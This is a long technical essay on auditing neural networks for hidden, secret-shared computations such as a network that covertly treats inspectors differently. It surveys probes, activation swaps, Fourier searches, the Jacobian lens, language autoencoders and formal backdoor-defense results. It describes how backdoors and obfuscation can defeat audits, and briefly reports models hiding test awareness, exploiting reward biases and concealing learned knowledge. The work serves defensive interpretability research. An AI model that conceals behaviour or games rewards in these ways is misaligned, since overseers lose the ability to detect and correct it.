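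When only *k* of the *n* units are shares, known methods are faster. According to *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024), they take about *n*^(*ck*) steps, for some constant *c* below 1. The method in *A faster subquadratic algorithm for finding outlier correlations* (2015) lowers *c* to roughly 0.8 for large *k*, and the number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of *n*. The number of steps still grows exponentially with the order of the code.

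Cryptographers believe the general problem is hard, but nobody has proved it. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) still has to assume that no algorithm solves it in time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of units. Such beliefs can change. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports an attack on lattice-based encryption, which experts had expected to withstand even quantum computers. That encryption rests on a different problem.

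An auditor of a neural network can sometimes avoid the noise altogether by labeling each email by whether the network replied honestly or evasively, instead of by who wrote it. Because the reader acts on a share even when it is wrong, these labels make the equations exact again, provided the reply always follows the reader's verdict and the auditor reads the bits correctly.

### Information that a reader can use

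The three shares carry one bit about *H* by the ordinary definition of mutual information, but a linear probe gets none of it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that depends on who is reading. First choose a class of allowed readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader gives a probability for each value of *H*, and its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability it gave to the true value. Then

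usable information = lowest loss without the activations − lowest loss with them

Without the activations, the best reader says that both values are equally likely, which gives a loss of 1 bit. For the split bit, the results are:

| Allowed readers | Usable information |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums of units | 0 bits |
| Weighted sums of units and products of two | 0 bits |
| Weighted sums of units and products of up to three | 1 bit |
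| Any function | 1 bit |

The last row is ordinary mutual information. A calculation on a set of activations can't increase their mutual information with *H*, but it can increase the usable information. When the network combines the three shares into one unit, the information available to a linear reader goes from 0 bits to 1. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message, which makes it far more useful to a human reader but adds no information in the ordinary sense.

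The definition uses the best reader in the class, which training may not find. A large enough neural probe can compute any parity, so the usable information for neural probes is 1 bit here. If an auditor trains a neural probe and gets 50% accuracy, that result reflects the limits of the training method as well as the contents of the layer.

### Did the probe work out the answer itself?

A powerful probe can also appear to find a computation that the network never performed. If the activations preserve the whole email, a probe could learn to recognise inspectors from the text, even if the network had never done so. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) argues that, with enough training data, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn any task from activations that preserve all the information in the input.

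They proposed checking a probe against a control task. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn this only by memorising words. They called the difference between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

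| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large neural probe was barely more accurate than the linear one and much better at memorising. Making it smaller helped, but dropout didn't consistently help. For the shop, an auditor could toss a coin for each sender and label all of that sender's emails with the result. A parity of three units wouldn't predict these labels on new emails, but a large neural probe that had learned to recognise senders would.

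A control task has to keep any shortcut that a probe might use on the real task. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether patching in an internal state from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in their main analysis did better than these controls.

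Researchers disagree about what selectivity measures. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that the control task doesn't resemble language, since "love" would always be a noun or always a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that its method scored well on a control task (74% accuracy), although other tests had suggested that the method was less able than the alternatives to learn a task by itself. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how briefly the labels can be described using the activations, which accounts for the effort a probe needs as well as its final accuracy.

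Another check is to apply the same method to a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. An auditor searching through triples could make the same mistake. With only 20 emails, about 160 of the 166 million triples would match *H* perfectly by chance.

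The paper recommends comparing a trained network with copies whose weights are random. In one test, the researchers trained probes on the language model BERT and on 100 randomised copies to detect whether film reviews were positive. Probes on every layer of BERT did better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. When the probes were trained to detect parts of speech instead, only those on BERT's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random copies.

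The other layers can still contain the information, since much of it was already in the words and survived a pass through random layers. The comparison measures what training added, which is not always what an auditor needs to know. In the Belgian shop's network, a probe might detect mismatches between language and address equally well in a random copy, because both are in the email. The trained network could still be the only one that acts on a mismatch.

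### Swapping activations

To find out what information a network acts on, the auditor has to change something inside it. In one method, the auditor runs the network on two emails and copies part of the activations from the second run into the first. If the copied part carries *H*, the network should treat the first email as if the second email's sender had written it. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of email pairs for which the network behaves as predicted.

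For the split bit, the results depend on which pairs of emails the auditor uses:

| Units copied | Inspector and customer | Two inspectors or two customers | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of the shares | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| One share | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two shares | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All three shares | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When one email is from an inspector and the other is from a customer, copying a single share changes the network's behaviour half of the time, while copying an unrelated unit never does. This difference disappears in the average over all pairs, where copying one or two shares looks the same as copying none. With the mixed pairs, the auditor can find the shares by copying one unit at a time. Reading only a few units at a time can miss a parity, but copying works because every share has to be able to change the result. With 20 pairs for each of the 1,000 units,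 this takes 20,000 runs, whatever the order of the code.

This works only if the reader's verdict shows in the reply. Spare shares could also defeat it, as they can defeat ablation. The result also depends on what value a unit is set to. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of two units that both copy the input and an output that is on if either unit is on. Setting one unit to 0 changes nothing, because the other still copies the input. Setting one to 1 when the input is 0 turns the output on, which shows that each unit can affect it.

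Information doesn't always line up with single units. Distributed alignment search, introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), automatically looks for the directions that carry it. The auditor starts with a simple algorithm the network might be using, such as "find out whether the writer is an inspector, then choose the reply". *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains that the method transforms the activations into separate parts, one for each of the algorithm's variables and one for everything irrelevant. Gradient descent adjusts the transformation until swapping a part changes the output as the algorithm predicts.

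The original version rotates the activations and needs the auditor to choose the size of each part. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) changed the method so that it learns the size too. Although rotations are linear, they can handle a bit split into three shares, because the method only has to move the shares together, not compute their parity. Over all pairs of emails, however, the search would get no signal until it included all three shares.

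A swap can succeed even if the network has stored only the information needed to compute the variable, not the variable itself. The 2023 paper found perfect alignments in two networks, one judging whether things were equal and the other whether one word implied another. The aligned part of the equality network couldn't be broken down further, but that of the word network consisted of separate representations of the words. Similarly, copying both "French" and "address in Wallonia" would transfer a mismatch in the Belgian network, although neither unit represents a mismatch by itself.

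### Maps that can fit anything

More flexible transformations could overcome the limits of linear ones, but their flexibility has to be restricted. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that the test is otherwise meaningless because, under the paper's assumptions, a suitable transformation exists for any network and any algorithm that solve the same task. The most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it.

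The reason is much the same as for probes. If every email produces a different pattern of activations, a flexible enough transformation can carry out the algorithm itself by identifying the email, computing what the algorithm would do with it, and setting the activations to values that produce the right output.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that gradient descent can find such transformations. They gave language models sentences in which one person gives something to another, and asked them to name the recipient. Using a flexible transformation, they matched an algorithm for this task to models with random weights, with 100% accuracy on held-out pairs. The match was also very good for small trained models that couldn't do the task. Linear transformations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained version of a larger model, which could do the task.

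The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the transformation from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. It also doesn't favour linear transformations, which could miss something that a network encodes nonlinearly. Even simple methods can leave several answers. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) found many incompatible explanations that fitted the evidence in small networks.

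Copying the values of individual units avoids this objection, because it uses no learned transformation that could perform the computation instead of the network. If replacing three particular units' values from one email with their values from another reliably changes how the network treats the sender, the network itself must be combining those units.

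## Which joint methods work when the auditor does not know what to look for?

An auditor who suspects that the network gives inspectors special treatment can label every email by its sender. If nobody has thought of the hidden quantity, there are no such labels, but the auditor still has the network's replies and can change any unit and run the network again. As with copying units between emails, changing a share can expose it even though reading it reveals nothing.

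In the shop's network with three shares, the reader's verdict is 1 when an odd number of units A, B and C are on. This is what happens when the auditor switches A on:

| B | C | Verdict with A off | Verdict with A on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The verdict changes every time, but the signed changes average to zero, so an auditor who relies on that average would conclude that A doesn't matter. An auditor who counts how often the verdict changes would rank A, B and C highest. Mathematicians call this frequency a unit's influence. Each share of a parity has an influence of 1, however many shares there are, and measuring influence takes about as many runs as copying units one at a time.

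A unit can have a high influence without being part of a code. For example, a unit for the word "not" turns praise into criticism and vice versa, so its effects also cancel on average. The test gives the auditor a shortlist of units whose effect depends heavily on the rest of the email, and most of them will probably be harmless.

### The cost of only watching

An attacker who measures a masked chip's power consumption is in a worse position, because the measurements are noisy. Suppose each one indicates the right value of a share 55% of the time. That leaves a tenth of each share's signal, and 0.1^*k* when *k* shares are combined. The number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly as one over the square of the remaining signal:

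| Shares | Signal left | Measurements, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 1 million |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 10 billion |

Chari, Jutla, Rao and Rohatgi proved in *Towards Sound Approaches to Counteract Power-Analysis Attacks* (1999) that this growth is exponential in the number of shares. This exponential growth is the main reason masking works in practice.

An auditor reads activations exactly, so this protection disappears, but some of it returns if the auditor reads the shares through an imperfect tool such as a sparse autoencoder. If the autoencoder's features gave the right value of each share only 80% of the time, a code of five shares would keep 8% of its signal, and the auditor would need about 165 times as many emails.

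### Spare shares and group ablation

Changing one unit at a time fails if the network has spare shares. Suppose it uses Shamir's scheme to split *H* into five shares, any three of which recover it, and the reader can detect when a share is missing. Switching off one or two of the five changes nothing. The auditor has to switch off three together, and only 10 of the 166 million triples in a layer of 1,000 units would work.

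Switching off larger groups greatly reduces the number of runs the search needs. A random group of 100 units contains at least three of the five shares about once in 120 tries. A group that breaks the code usually contains exactly three, and switching any one of them back on restores the verdict. Another 100 runs, each switching one unit back on, therefore identify all three. But the right change is hard to recognise, because switching off a tenth of a layer also disturbs much that has nothing to do with *H*.

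Wrong shares do more damage than missing ones. With five shares and a threshold of three, a reader can correct only one wrong share, so copying in two shares from another email may be enough to make it recover the wrong value.

Language models store facts with similar redundancy. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), Chinese press coverage of the two neuron studies by Shone and Dunlap, reports that removing a fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. Intervening on the neurons that recall the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* made the model name Borges instead of García Márquez. A successful group ablation can therefore produce a fluent and plausible answer, so an auditor who checks only whether the network still works would miss its effect.

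### Which units belong together?

An interaction score measures whether two units have a joint effect beyond their separate ones. If *f* is some measure of the output, the score for A and B is

*f*(both off) − *f*(only A off) − *f*(only B off) + *f*(neither off)

Shilov and colleagues measured changes in predictions for the two most important neurons in the group that makes Llama choose a vowel after "an". These changes give the two neurons a score of about 0.57, which is nearly all of their effect.

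For the three shares, the score of A and B is −2 on an email where A and B are on and C is off, and +2 on an email where all three are on. These scores cancel out when averaged across emails, as the single-unit effects do, so the auditor should again look at the size of the score on each email. A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs, but if the influence test has narrowed the units to a shortlist of 30, there are only 435 pairs to score.

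Without a shortlist, larger groups are hard to search. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual interaction scores consider every group up to a chosen size. The computation needed for groups of *d* among *n* parts grows as *n*^*d*, and in practice these methods stop at about 20 parts.

### Searching with parities

Fourier methods look for important groups without listing them all. Write each unit as +1 when it is on and −1 when it is off, and do the same for the verdict. Every possible verdict is then a weighted sum of parities, with one weight for each group of units. The AND of two units, for example, is

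−½ + ½A + ½B + ½AB

The three-share code is the single term ABC, so it has a weight of 1 on the full group and 0 on every smaller group. The squares of the weights always add up to 1, and a unit's influence is the sum of the squared weights of all groups that contain it.

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which two cryptographers published in 1989, finds the large weights by elimination. Take a layer of four units in which 1, 3 and 4 are the shares:

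| Step | Groups with the new unit | Groups without it | Keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 | With 1 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | Without 2 |
| Unit 3 | 1 | 0 | With 3 |
| Unit 4 | 1 | 0 | With 4 |

Each number is the total squared weight of all groups that fit the choices so far. To estimate it, the auditor runs the network in pairs. Within a pair, the units not yet considered keep the same random values, while those already considered get new ones in the second run. The auditor multiplies the two verdicts together, then by the values of the chosen units in both runs, and averages the result over many pairs. After the first step, for instance, units 3 and 4 contribute the same factor to both verdicts and cancel, which leaves only unit 1.

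For 1,000 units, this takes at most 2,000 estimates for each important group, or 400,000 runs with 100 pairs per estimate. These numbers are the same for three shares or 500. The method also tolerates errors, because the auditor can choose the activations. If the verdict is wrong at random in 10% of runs, the right group still has a squared weight of 0.64. An auditor who can only collect examples has no practical way to find a high-order parity among 1,000 units, even with an error rate of 5%.

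But a network may behave strangely when someone sets a thousand neurons at random. *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2025) therefore treats the output as zero for any combination of activations that never occurs with real inputs, and argues that the algorithm's guarantees still hold. This looks optimistic for a wide layer, because the algorithm needs pairs of runs that agree on every unit not yet considered, and two real emails will almost never agree on 999 units. The auditor would have to either use unnatural activations or do a much harder search.

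Correlations in real inputs cause another problem. If two units always fire together, the algorithm can swap one for the other and report large groups where a single unit would do. Reing and colleagues filter out any unit that mostly repeats the units already in a group. In the Belgian shop's network, "French" and "address in Wallonia" agree on 90% of emails (a correlation of 0.8). A strict filter would discard the second unit as a repeat of the first, even though the few emails on which they disagree are the ones that matter. The method records such repeats, however, so an auditor who studied the record might recover the pair.

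In tests on a known function of four bits, activation spectroscopy measured the importance of each bit perfectly. It remained perfect with a fifth input that never changed, whereas the standard methods rated this useless input as important, often above all the others. With 96 random inputs added instead, its measurements were slightly off but still more accurate than those of the other methods that could run.

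Reing and colleagues then applied it to one layer of RoBERTa, a language model trained to recognise emotions in text. It returned groups of up to four neurons. Changing at least one of these groups altered the model's classification for 32.4% of 6,400 sentences. Changing single neurons gave a different result from changing the group in only 0.96% of cases. In one such case, changing neuron 700 altered the classification of a podcast review, but changing neurons 436 and 744 as well cancelled the effect. This is an interaction but not a hidden code, because changing neuron 700 alone was enough to reveal its importance.

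SPEX uses the same weights but searches more efficiently. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which sets of words to hide from a model, so finding an important group is like decoding a garbled message. With Kang and colleagues' settings, a 1,000-word input takes about 38,000 runs of the model, although it contains about 8 × 10¹² possible groups of five words. They set the method up for groups of up to about five words and report that most of the important groups are smaller.

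It correctly treated "never fails" as a unit in a film review, whereas simpler methods counted "never" and "fails" as separate signs of praise. In a question-answering test with 128 sentences, the three sentences it found most important as a group were exactly those that people had marked as necessary. The method can fail if many groups matter at once. *ProxySPEX* (2025) cites evidence that transformers have sparse spectra, in which few weights are large, but this evidence concerns ordinary behaviour.

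SPEX hides words, but an auditor could switch off neurons in the same patterns. A parity would be an easy target because all its weight is on one group. On a single email, though, the method would find only the shares that happened to be on, because switching off a share that is already off does nothing. The auditor would need several emails to find them all.

### Measuring synergy directly

Partial information decomposition seems designed for this problem, since it separates what units reveal together from what they reveal alone. But it has a term for every way of combining groups of sources, and Liardi and colleagues note that the number of terms grows with the Dedekind numbers, a famously fast-growing sequence:

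| Units | Terms |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |
| 6 | 7,828,352 |
| 7 | 2.4 trillion |

The full decomposition stops being practical at about six units. Riedl and Rosas list four alternatives: calculate only the terms of interest, use a simplified decomposition, analyse many small groups and combine the results, or calculate a single summary number. Analysing small groups finds nothing if reading the code takes more units than each group contains. The language model studies they describe measured pairs, so a perfect code split into three shares would have scored zero.

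O-information, one of the summary numbers, can be computed without choosing a target, so an auditor can use it without a specific suspicion. It is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. But three independent shares score zero unless the verdict is included, which brings the score to −2 bits. Four other units that all copy one random bit, unrelated to the shares, score +2 bits, so a set containing both groups scores zero even with the verdict included.

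Another test measures whether a quantity calculated from the whole layer predicts its own future value better than the units do separately. The score is the information the whole gives about that future value, minus the sum of what each unit gives alone. If the reader's verdict carried over from one token to the next, three perfect shares would score 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If two other units also revealed the verdict openly, the score would fall to 1 − 2 = −1 bit, and the test would miss the code. Riedl and Rosas mention recent work that uses gradient descent to learn which quantity to test. The auditor then doesn't need to suspect a particular quantity, but gradient descent is poor at finding parities.

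For large groups of brain cells, Lorenz and colleagues recommend first compressing the activity into fewer numbers. Some of their compression methods need labels. Those that don't, such as principal component analysis, keep the directions in which activity varies most, so they would discard early on a share stored in the difference between 0.9 and 1.0.

### Working back from the reply

An auditor can also start with a reply and trace it back to the units that produced it, then to the earlier units that produced those. A single backward calculation estimates every unit's effect on the reply to one email, so tracing takes far less computation than changing the units one by one. It can find the shares of a code of any order, because each share affects the reply to any given email. Arora and colleagues found their circuits of neurons with this kind of tracing.

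The results can be hard to interpret. In the version of the Belgian network with three stock replies, the first evasive reply gets a score of A − B. On a French email to Flanders, the whole score comes from the "French" unit, because "address in Wallonia" is off. This trace would suggest that the network is evasive because the email is in French. A trace of a Dutch email to Wallonia would suggest that the address is the reason. Both traces are correct, but the rule becomes clear only when the auditor also traces a French email to Wallonia and sees the two units cancel.

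Large models have many more steps to trace. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an account of Anthropic's work on Claude, reports that the method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts. A person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words. An auditor could do this for a reply that already looks suspicious, but not for millions of ordinary ones.

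### Taking the weights apart

Weight decomposition looks for a network's mechanisms directly by splitting its weights into components that add up to the original weights. A training procedure adjusts the components so that each is simple and only a few are needed for any one input. The auditor can then remove the components that an input supposedly doesn't need and check whether the output stays the same.

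This could help because the part of the network that reads the shares is itself a mechanism, even if its inputs look innocent. For the first evasive reply in the Belgian network, the natural component would add the activation of "French" and subtract that of "address in Wallonia". An auditor who saw this could work out that the network compares language with region, which neither unit's label mentions. Order matters less here, since a component that reads ten shares needs weights on all ten.

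One reason for caution is that the method might split a reader made of many neurons into several components, each as harmless-looking as a share. Another is that it favours components that are rarely needed, whereas a parity is in use on every input. Researchers tested the first methods of this kind in 2025, mainly on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The procedure also has to train a second set of weights for the whole network.

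### Turning activations into words

Several newer tools describe an entire activation vector in words, so the auditor doesn't need to choose a group of units. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026, asks what an activation would tend to make the model say. For each layer ℓ, it calculates

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

Here *h*_ℓ is the residual stream (the model's running total) at layer ℓ, and *h*_final is its value at the end. The matrix *J*_ℓ records how much each number in *h*_final changes, on average, when each number in *h*_ℓ changes slightly. The average covers the current and all later positions in a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation vector by *J*_ℓ and applying the model's output step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary.

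The lens has revealed thoughts that models didn't express. It showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of its reward system, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code. When a model recognised that it was being tested, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". Suppressing those representations sometimes brought out harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed.

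The lens would miss a parity at the layer where the shares are stored. Apart from a rescaling, the lens is a weighted sum whose weights are average effects. Each share pushes the word "inspector" up in half of all contexts and down in the other half, as in the table for unit A, so its average effect is zero. The lens may find the verdict later if the reader writes it in a form the model could put into words, but the model doesn't have to do that. Gurnee and colleagues found that the part the lens reads holds only a minority of what a model represents, and that the model could still speak fluently and make automatic inferences with that part suppressed.

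Natural-language autoencoders can in principle read combinations of any order. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the model under study, one to turn an activation vector into a written description and the other to reconstruct the vector from that description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction.

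That reward does little to encourage mention of a hidden quantity. The three shares determine *H*, so a description that gives their values gains nothing by adding their parity. Descriptions may also omit faint shares. A unit that is equally likely to be at 0.9 or 1.0 has a variance of 0.0025, compared with 0.25 for one that switches between 0 and 1, so the penalty for leaving it out is a hundredth as large. If a description says that the writer is probably an inspector, the describer may have inferred this itself from traces of the email's text, as a powerful probe can.

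Even so, these descriptions have helped in practice. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed these findings with other methods. Noqta reports that on a benchmark in which AI auditors investigate deliberately misaligned models, auditors with this tool identified the hidden motive 12–15% of the time, compared with under 3% for the alternatives. They still missed it at least 85% of the time, even though nobody had tried to encode the motives as a parity.

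Activation oracles are language models trained to take another model's activations as part of their input and answer questions about them, rather than describe them freely. Anthropic lists them among the tools it tried in the Opus 4.6 audit. An auditor could ask a broad question, such as whether the model is concealing anything. But the oracle must have learned to combine the right units, and training on ordinary activations gives it no examples of secret shares.

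Such tools are becoming more necessary. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An auditor who has a copy of the model from before some extra training can start by looking at the differences between the two versions. Shone and Dunlap chose which neurons to compare based on what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, according to the Jacobian lens. Their comparison is the best available measure of what an auditor can achieve by reading units one at a time.

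They tested it on 68 small sets of weight changes, of which 58 had a hidden behaviour and 10 did not. One model would talk about Israeli food only when the date was 2027. Others gave hints about a secret word but never said it. According to 新智元, Claude Opus 5.5 audited each of the 58 three times with each of three sets of tools:

| Tools | Correct |
|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 40% |
| Outputs, plus pushing the model along the directions that finetuning changed most | 61% |
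| Both, plus neuron readings | 75% |

The auditor with neuron readings identified the Israeli food behaviour all three times, although none of its test prompts mentioned 2027. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the answers, using a description of what each model had learned.

Shone and Dunlap found evidence that unlearning often hides knowledge. They tested models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity facts on 1,987 multiple-choice questions. Some scored close to 25% when asked to choose a letter, about the same as guessing. They then removed the letters and compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer. In 14 of 23 models, the right answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

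新智元 describes two ways this happened. Some methods made cybersecurity text act as a trigger that disrupted the model's calculations. For two of them, removing a single direction from the activations raised how often the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. Other methods let the model work out the answer but suppressed it near the output by making neurons that are active on all text fire 3 to 50 times as strongly, and sometimes hundreds of times. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back some of the answers.

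One direction or a few dozen strongly altered neurons were enough to hide the knowledge and to find it, so none of this needed a high-order code. Minder and colleagues showed that training on a narrow topic leaves strong traces, so planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find.

The comparison would probably have located a code of order three. Finetuning has to change the neurons that carry the shares to add such a code, so on many inputs their activations would differ from the original model's. Those differences would look random and would not reveal any link to inspectors. But if only 50 neurons had changed noticeably, they would form 19,600 triples, compared with 1.6 × 10¹⁶ among all 460,000 neurons, and the auditor could test each of the 19,600 against the model's replies.

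Working out what the code meant would be harder. The lens shows each neuron's average contribution, so a neuron that carried a share and was labelled "thanks" would still look like a neuron about thanks. The auditor might notice changed neurons that promote evasive phrases without learning what triggers them. Nothing in a single share points to an inspector, whereas individual neurons can represent a single fact such as the date 2027.

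The shortlist also depends on the change being concentrated in a few neurons. Finetuning can shift thousands of neurons slightly, and if the concealed computation is spread thinly among them, the changes that carry it might rank far below harmless changes of style. If the code developed during the original training, the auditor would have no clean version of the model to compare with, although checkpoints saved earlier in that training could partly substitute for one.

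## Is there a limit that no joint method can pass?

Every method described so far misses some kind of code, though a better method might not. To find out whether any method could always succeed, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues modelled the problem as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). An attacker adds a backdoor to a function, and a defender with an auditor's full access tries to notice it.

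### The backdoor game

Each function in the game outputs yes or no and comes from a fixed class, such as all networks of a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses how common each input is and picks an original function *f*.
2. Chance draws one input *t*, the trigger.
3. The attacker sees the trigger and picks a backdoored function *g*. It must answer differently from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs:

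*g*(*t*) ≠ *f*(*t*) and *P*( *g*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*) ) ≤ ε

4. A coin toss decides whether the defender gets *f* with a fresh random input or *g* with the trigger. The defender can read the whole function and see its answers on random inputs, and then has to say which pair it is.

In the shop's case, *f* would treat all emails alike and *g* would make an exception for a few. As each email arrives, the defender has to decide whether the network is about to make an exception for it. This is easier than an audit in one respect, because the defender doesn't have to find the trigger.

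A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class is defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a single strategy that wins with at least that probability against every attacker, including attackers who know the strategy.

The random draw is essential. Suppose every function in the class accepts exactly one input. An attacker who could choose both functions after seeing the trigger would pick an *f* that accepts the trigger and a *g* that accepts some other input. In either case, the defender would almost always get a function and an input it rejects, and would have no way to tell the two cases apart.

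### What unlimited computation can do

The result depends on the class's VC dimension, *d*, which is the largest number of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. For parities of any group drawn from 1,000 units, *d* is 1,000. If 1,000 inputs each switch on a single, different unit, a parity outputs yes for exactly the inputs whose units are in its group. Any group is allowed, so every pattern is possible.

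Christiano and colleagues proved that, with unlimited computation, the best possible confidence is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε) )

where Θ hides a constant factor. The defender can therefore be nearly certain of winning only if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

The parities show why the defender cannot succeed with a larger ε. Suppose those 1,000 inputs are equally common and the attacker starts with a random group. The attacker then adds the trigger's unit to the group, or removes it if it is already there, which changes the answer on one input in 1,000. The result is also a random group, so the defender can only guess whether it was changed.

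When ε is small, the defender can relearn the function. Suppose *g* differs from *f* on one input in a million. The defender takes 200,000 examples of the given function's outputs and uses them to predict its output on the given input. At least 80% of the time, none of the examples is an input where *f* and *g* differ, so the defender is in effect predicting *f*'s output. If the function's actual output keeps differing from predictions made with fresh batches of examples, the input is probably a trigger. With *d* = 1,000, the proof gives the defender about a 98.5% chance of winning.

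### What limited computation can do

The general prediction method in that proof takes exponential time. But some classes of functions have an efficient learning algorithm, which finds an accurate copy of any function in the class from random examples in polynomial time. The defender can predict with that algorithm instead, and the rest of the proof barely changes, so any class that can be learned efficiently also has an efficient defence. This includes parities of clean bits, of any order, because Gaussian elimination learns them.

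Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree checks one input bit after another until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. If all inputs are equally common, a leaf reached after *k* checks receives a fraction 2^(−*k*) of them. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, fewer than one input in 1,000 needs 20 or more checks.

Now suppose *f* and *g* are such trees and differ on at most one input in a trillion, a fraction of about 2^(−40). Every input that reaches the same two leaves as the trigger gets different answers from *f* and *g*, so the depths of those leaves must add up to at least 40. The trigger is random, so its leaf in *f* is almost certainly less than 20 deep, and its leaf in *g* must then be more than 20 deep. The defender only has to count the questions on the given input. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it relies on how the function reaches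 its answer.

An example credited to Thomas Read shows how a mechanistic defence can fail when it checks one component at a time. With 21 input bits, let *f* return 1 when bits 20 and 21 are both on. Let *g* do the same, but also return 1 when bits 1 to 20 are all on, so that it differs from *f* on one input in about two million. Written plainly, *g* needs a component that detects this rare pattern, and that component would stand out whenever it fired. Read found an equivalent formula that passes a running value from bit to bit, and bit 21 often switches that value on for ordinary inputs. On random inputs, every component receives each possible combination of values at least one time in eight, so no component looks unusual when the trigger arrives.

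Reading the running value and bit 21 together would expose this backdoor. By the tenth bit, only one input in 2,048 has the running value on and bit 21 off. No component of the formula receives both values, so an auditor would have to think of pairing them.

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, someone who deliberately plants a hidden behaviour in a general circuit can scramble the circuit so that detecting the behaviour is infeasible, even for a defender who has the whole circuit and the trigger. A defender with unlimited computing power could still detect it, whereas no amount of computing power can recover a secret from too few of Shamir's shares, because the information is missing.

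Christiano and colleagues left open whether the same is true of shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input's size. This matters for transformers because an efficient defence for shallow circuits should cover a single forward pass, though not a long response in which the network takes its own earlier tokens as input.

### Does every surprising behaviour have an explanation?

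There may be a general reason for optimism about cases that are not deliberately scrambled. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has suggested that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about circuits.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which map each 3*n*-bit input to a different 3*n*-bit output. The coincidence is that no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros. For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing such an output. About a thousand would be expected to do so, and the chance that none does is roughly *e*^(−1024). A circuit with this property presumably has some structure that explains it. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

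According to the conjecture, there is a fast checking program that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation. For every circuit with the property, some reasonably short explanation passes the check, while for 99% of random circuits none does. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones. Refuting one of the stronger versions would therefore cast doubt on either the weaker version or the assumption.

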